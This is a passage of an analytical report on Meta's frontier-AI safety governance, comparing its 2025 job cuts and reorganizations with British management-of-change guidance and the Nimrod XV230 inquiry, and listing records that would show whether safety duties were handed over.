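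A feature can also make a model more dangerous. Under Version 2, adding code execution tools, deep research or agent software may call for a new preparedness report if it materially increases a model's dangerous abilities, but Meta does not name who decides whether an increase is material. A product team could describe such a tool as a convenience for programmers, receive an instant decision, and launch it under the old rating. Meta could greatly reduce this risk by adding one question about new tools to the form and sending every "yes" to the preparedness team. It may already ask such a question, and it has caught at least one change of this kind, since it published a separate report on Muse Spark Contemplating, which coordinates several agents. All three reports predate the Muse agent, launched in September 2026, although Meta had tested Muse Spark 1.1 working as an agent in July.

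Version 2 of the framework covers only catastrophes that are immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta concedes that catastrophic harms which unfold gradually or can be partly remedied "remain serious", but leaves them to "other safety and integrity processes", which probably include the product risk review. For example, the framework's tests would not be designed to detect a chatbot slowly distorting what millions of people believe. The integrity review might detect it, but that is one of the areas Meta considered automating.

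Staffing also links the product risk reviews to the framework. Risk and compliance teams took part in the Muse Spark review, and the October cuts may have left fewer of these staff available. The internal governance function may also belong to Protti's organization, since both oversee compliance for products, but Meta has not said so. If it does belong there, the main check on Wang from outside his division is in a department that shrank six months before version 2 came out.

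A weaker product review does limited damage because it does not change a model's scores on virology or hacking tests, lower its risk threshold, or relieve Wang and the director of their duties. It also matters much less once Meta publishes a model's weights, because people who download them can build their own apps, which Meta does not review.

Improving the product review would not make up for poor frontier testing. Even an excellent privacy review would not show whether a chatbot could help a trained biologist make a pathogen more dangerous. The FTC's assessor could not step in if Meta skipped testing for that risk, because the FTC's order protects personal information. Evidence about how well Meta applies the framework has to come mainly from the preparedness reports and the people who approve the releases.

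## Judging the reorganizations by the rules of high-hazard industries

A company that runs a chemical plant or a nuclear site should check any change for danger before making it. This practice, known as management of change, covers new equipment, and British regulators apply it to reorganizations too. By this standard, Meta's job cuts of October 2025 left almost no time for handover. Outsiders cannot see whether Meta took most of the practice's other steps, and no published report shows that anyone who lost a job had a duty under the Frontier AI Framework.

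### Management of change for organizations

The main British guidance is HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, an information sheet from 2003. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator. The sheet is still core guidance for onshore sites with major accident hazards, according to HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?*

HSE wrote it because companies often analyzed reorganizations less carefully than changes to their plant, sometimes with fatal results. In 1992, a fire at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, killed five employees while a vessel containing unstable sludge was being cleaned. After a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the cleaning, and their manager was overworked.

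The guidance comes down to five steps:

1. List the safety tasks. The company identifies everyone the change will affect and what they do for safety, including paperwork and emergency roles. HSE suggests keeping a permanent register, which nuclear operators must have by law.
2. Give each task a new holder. Planners compare the old and new organizations to find tasks that nobody has taken over, people who need training, and people who will have too much to do.
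3. Assess the risks. HSE separates the risks of the new structure from the risks of the move to it. Planners test the new arrangements against realistic emergencies, and independent reviewers challenge the plan.
4. Phase the handover. The company makes the change in stages, supports people in new safety roles, and does not cut staff until it has finished the actions that the assessment called for.
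5. Review the change afterwards. Effects can be slow to appear, so HSE gives six months to a year later as an example of when to look again. The company should be ready to reverse its decision.

HSE also warns that experienced staff often do useful things that no procedure mentions, and that the company loses this knowledge unless it talks to them before they leave.

This advice is not compulsory, but nuclear site licenses require operators to control any reorganization that may affect safety, and to submit the most significant ones to the regulator for agreement beforehand. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) is newer guidance for the oil and gas industry, and covers changes in staffing and management as well as technology. None of these rules applies to an AI company, but they are useful here as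 a description of what a careful company does.

### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review into the loss, attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe (*Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, 2013). In the review's October 2009 report, he traced the weakening of safety management in the Ministry of Defence to eight years of cuts and reorganizations (chapter titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*).

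In April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics organizations of the army, navy and air force. The head of the new body, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting its costs by 20% in five years, on top of savings the government had already demanded. By mid-2002 the organization had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives, and more change programs followed. Meanwhile the Nimrods had more work because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and delays to their replacement kept the thirty-year-old aircraft in service longer than planned.

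Cowan told the review that he had made no overall risk assessment before setting the target. He argued that managers would assess each measure as it came up. Haddon-Cave rejected this, because a program of that size was bound to take time and attention from safety, whatever the merits of each measure. The ministry did not formally require such assessments until 2006, but Haddon-Cave did not accept that as an excuse either.

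Haddon-Cave described several ways the changes did harm, including the dilution of duties. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the Royal Air Force, whose holder had overseen the airworthiness of every type of aircraft and had questioned the officers in charge of each one in person. Full audits became rarer, and those that remained tended to check paperwork. An aircraft safety committee that the Chief Engineer used to chair passed to officers of lower and lower rank. With so many bodies sharing the work, he wrote, the ministry had in effect "orphaned" risk, "with everyone involved but no-one responsible".

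Another was the combination of two posts. Group Captain George Baber led the team that kept the Nimrods flying, and his job was to deliver on time and within budget. He was also the team's project engineer, responsible for insisting on good practice and safety. Haddon-Cave concluded that the two jobs are in tension, and that the decision to combine them was too important to leave to the person who would hold both. He did not criticize Baber's appointment, since the ministry routinely let qualified leaders choose to hold both posts and Baber looked like an excellent candidate.

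Distraction was another problem. Baber's letter of appointment heavily emphasized the change program and put his responsibility for airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs. His team had to produce a safety case, a document that should identify an aircraft's hazards and show that the operator has dealt with them. Baber and a senior colleague were so busy with savings and contracts that they gave the safety case too little attention, and it missed the danger that destroyed XV230.

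Haddon-Cave judged these organizational failures a significant cause of the loss, though he also blamed individuals. He was investigating a single accident, and he admitted that it was hard to trace particular effects to any one of the ten weakened safeguards he listed. A self-published website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, claims that the deepest cuts to airworthiness came in the early 1990s, a period he praised, and that Cowan's savings made little or no difference. The site is a weak source, but it raises a fair doubt about how much of the decline began in 2000.

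The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, many of which were about clarifying responsibility, according to his 2013 speech, *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary).

### The October 2025 cuts, step by step

Meta told its American staff about the cuts on the morning of Wednesday 22 October. Wang said in a memo that they would know by 7 a.m. Pacific time whether their jobs were affected, as Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) reported. Capoot's *Meta cuts 600 jobs from artificial intelligence unit* quotes the message that at least some affected employees received. It said that their employment would end on 21 November, that they were in a "non-working notice period" until then, and that their internal access "will be removed". Buntz (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers*, writes that Meta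 revoked access immediately.

These employees therefore stayed on the payroll for thirty days but had no working days to hand over their work. Meta could have arranged handovers before 22 October, some people may have answered former colleagues' questions out of goodwill, and those who found other jobs at Meta could still be reached. The terms may have been different abroad. Particle.news' *Meta Cuts 600 Jobs in Superintelligence Lab to Speed Decisions*, an aggregator's summary of a leaked email, reports that staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa would go through a consultation first.

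Meta had a good reason to cut off access quickly. An unhappy employee with a working login could copy model weights or damage systems, and the framework commits Meta to guarding the weights of its most dangerous models. But a company that locks people out on the day it tells them about the cuts has to finish the first four steps before that day, usually in secret. HSE advises including the people who do the work in planning the change, because they know what the work involves. It is hard to see how Meta could have followed that advice and kept the cuts confidential.

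| Step | What is public about October 2025 | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| List the safety tasks | The framework describes tasks without naming their holders; Meta has published no register | No |
| Give each task a new holder | Some of the same people assessed models before and after the cuts | In part, for testing only |
| Assess the risks | Parts of Wang's memo, which explain why Meta made the cuts | No |
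| Phase the handover | At least some staff stopped work when they received notice | Yes, for those staff |
| Review the change afterwards | Version 2 of the framework followed in April 2026, but Meta did not present it as a review of the cuts | Only if Meta publishes a review |

The second row has the best evidence in Meta's favor, but that evidence does not cover the other people the framework relied on, such as the reviewers who joined a release decision "as needed".

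The evidence doesn't show whether the cuts removed anyone with a duty under the framework. Buntz puts the division's remaining staff at just under 3,000, so Meta cut about one job in six, and most of the people who left probably had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But even a full list of their names would not settle the question, because Meta had never said who held the duties. Under HSE's approach, the company would have a register of who held them and could answer quickly.

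Undocumented knowledge is the most likely to be lost. Suppose one engineer knew, but never wrote down, that a hacking test gives misleadingly low scores unless someone first repairs a broken tool. The next assessor would run the test, get a low score and rate the model as safer than it is, without anyone noticing the mistake.

HSE asks companies for effort in proportion to the hazard, so the care Meta owed in October also depends on how large the hazard was. The only risk level Meta had published by then was "moderate", for Code World Model, which might have justified a short assessment. But HSE also wants companies to consider conditions they can foresee, and Meta was already rebuilding its technology for Muse Spark, which it would rate high for chemical and biological risk less than six months later.

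### Where the comparison with XV230 holds

Meta reorganized its AI teams three times and made one round of job cuts in under five months. HSE tells companies not to make too many changes at once, because some will then get too little attention. Each step may have looked harmless for safety when Meta took it, which was roughly Cowan's defense. Haddon-Cave's reply, that someone has to consider the changes together, applies here too. A manager who checked only the October cuts would not have asked whether the August breakup of AGI Foundations had already left a duty with no one responsible for it.

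New posts make this harder. Wang was Meta's first chief AI officer, according to Fortune (2025), so he had no predecessor to brief him on the job. The ministry, despite its failings, handled this better by keeping the three outgoing logistics chiefs in place for a year while the new organization started work. Meta came closest to this with Janardhan's handover of the infrastructure group.

Both organizations also set goals that drew attention away from safety. The ministry wanted savings, and none of the twelve top-level risks in its logistics organization's 2003 business plan concerned safety. Meta wanted speed and, according to Axios, had concluded that its older AI efforts were too bureaucratic. Wang's promise of "fewer conversations" implies that discussion slows work down. The press has quoted only parts of his memo, so he may have discussed safety in the rest. But employees who read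 that their leader wants faster decisions will reasonably hesitate to ask for another round of tests.

The closest match is that Wang has the same conflict of duties as Baber. He heads the division that builds the models and, since April 2026, has also been the officer who approves them. Meta's arrangement is better in one respect, because its Director of Alignment and Risk works on safety full-time. Baber had a safety manager too, but Haddon-Cave found that the manager lacked oversight and was left to handle the safety case. Wang's attention to the director's work therefore matters as much as having a director.

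Haddon-Cave admired a different arrangement, in which the Chief Engineer was a senior officer with no aircraft program of his own to deliver. The auditors, a wing commander and four squadron leaders, spent all their time visiting the teams and reported directly to the officer who had delegated authority to those teams. Meta's internal governance function might do something similar, but Meta has not described it in enough detail to tell.

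### Where the comparison fails

Nobody has traced an accident to Meta's reorganizations. The closest candidate is the hacking incident of August 2026, which Meta and its contractor, Irregular, blamed on a faulty test environment, but no report connects it with the job cuts. The incident is still relevant to HSE's advice that companies hiring contractors for safety-critical work should keep enough expertise of their own to judge and supervise that work. It is unknown whether Meta had lost any of that expertise by the time of the incident.

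A clean record is weak evidence this early. XV230 caught fire more than six years after the ministry's merger. Auditors had praised the Nimrod team's safety management as "comprehensive and robust" in February 2004, and a second audit in September 2005 was also largely favorable. Because a clean record can mislead, HSE prefers indicators of whether a company is controlling a risk, such as overtime or a maintenance backlog, to a count of accidents. For Meta, the equivalents would be the time assessors get with each model before launch, or the number of planned tests still unfinished on release day. Meta publishes neither figure. It has also said less over time about who approved its Muse releases, which is a poor substitute for those figures but a bad sign.

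Meta can also argue that its structure is now simpler, and Haddon-Cave's findings support that argument. He blamed the ministry for a tangle of boards and overlapping authorities, and he wanted short, clear lines of responsibility. For Meta's largest models the line now leads to Wang, but a clear line does not ensure that anyone checks his work.

Meta may have ended up with a better arrangement than it started with, whereas the ministry weakened the strong safety system it had in the 1990s. Meta's framework had no named owners when the reorganizations began and two afterwards. HSE says that a reorganization is often a chance to make accountability clearer, and the new post of chief AI officer gave the framework an obvious owner.

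HSE distinguishes the risks during a reorganization from the risks after it, and a company can control the second without controlling the first. Version 2 is evidence about the arrangement Meta ended up with, but it provides very little evidence about the months from May 2025 to April 2026, when Meta was moving the work around and had not yet publicly given the duties to anyone. A nuclear operator would have had to show before a major reorganization that it could control both kinds of risk.

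Aircraft and AI models also differ in how often they need attention. A Nimrod needed inspection and repair throughout its service, so a gap in oversight could matter on any flight. Much of the framework's work comes before a release, and Muse Spark did not reach the public until more than five months after the cuts, so Meta had time to find and fill a gap before the next big decision. However, the framework also calls for testing models during training and protecting their weights, which Meta must do even when no launch is near.

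Finally, the ministry was short of money, and the Nimrod team had to do more work with fewer resources. Meta, by contrast, was hiring for TBD Lab and spending heavily on computing power throughout. Its testers were therefore less likely to be short of resources, though money for chips and star researchers does not necessarily reach the people who test for biological weapons.

The comparison is most useful for judging how Meta handled the transition and divided the jobs. It does not show that Meta's models became more dangerous.

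### Records that would settle the question

Meta could show that it managed the changes well with a handful of documents, most of which need no technical detail about its models:

- A register of the framework's duties and their holders, dated before the reorganization of 27 May 2025 and updated after each later change.
- A risk assessment of the reorganizations as a whole, dated before the notices of 22 October, with comments from someone outside Wang's division.
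- Handover notes for every duty holder who left or changed jobs, or a signed statement that none did.
- Figures for the number of assessors and the time they had with each model, before and after the cuts.
- A review of the changes from between April and October 2026, listing any duty that had lapsed and the date on which someone took it over.
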